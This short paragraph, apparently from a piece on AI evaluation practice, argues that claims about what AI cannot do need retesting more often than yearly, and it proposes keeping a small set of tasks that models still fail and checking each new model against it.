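A year is too long to wait before retesting a claim that AI in general "cannot" do something, since developers now release major models every few weeks. Evaluators could keep a small set of tasks that models still fail and test each new model on it. If a model solved one, a full test could measure how often it succeeds.
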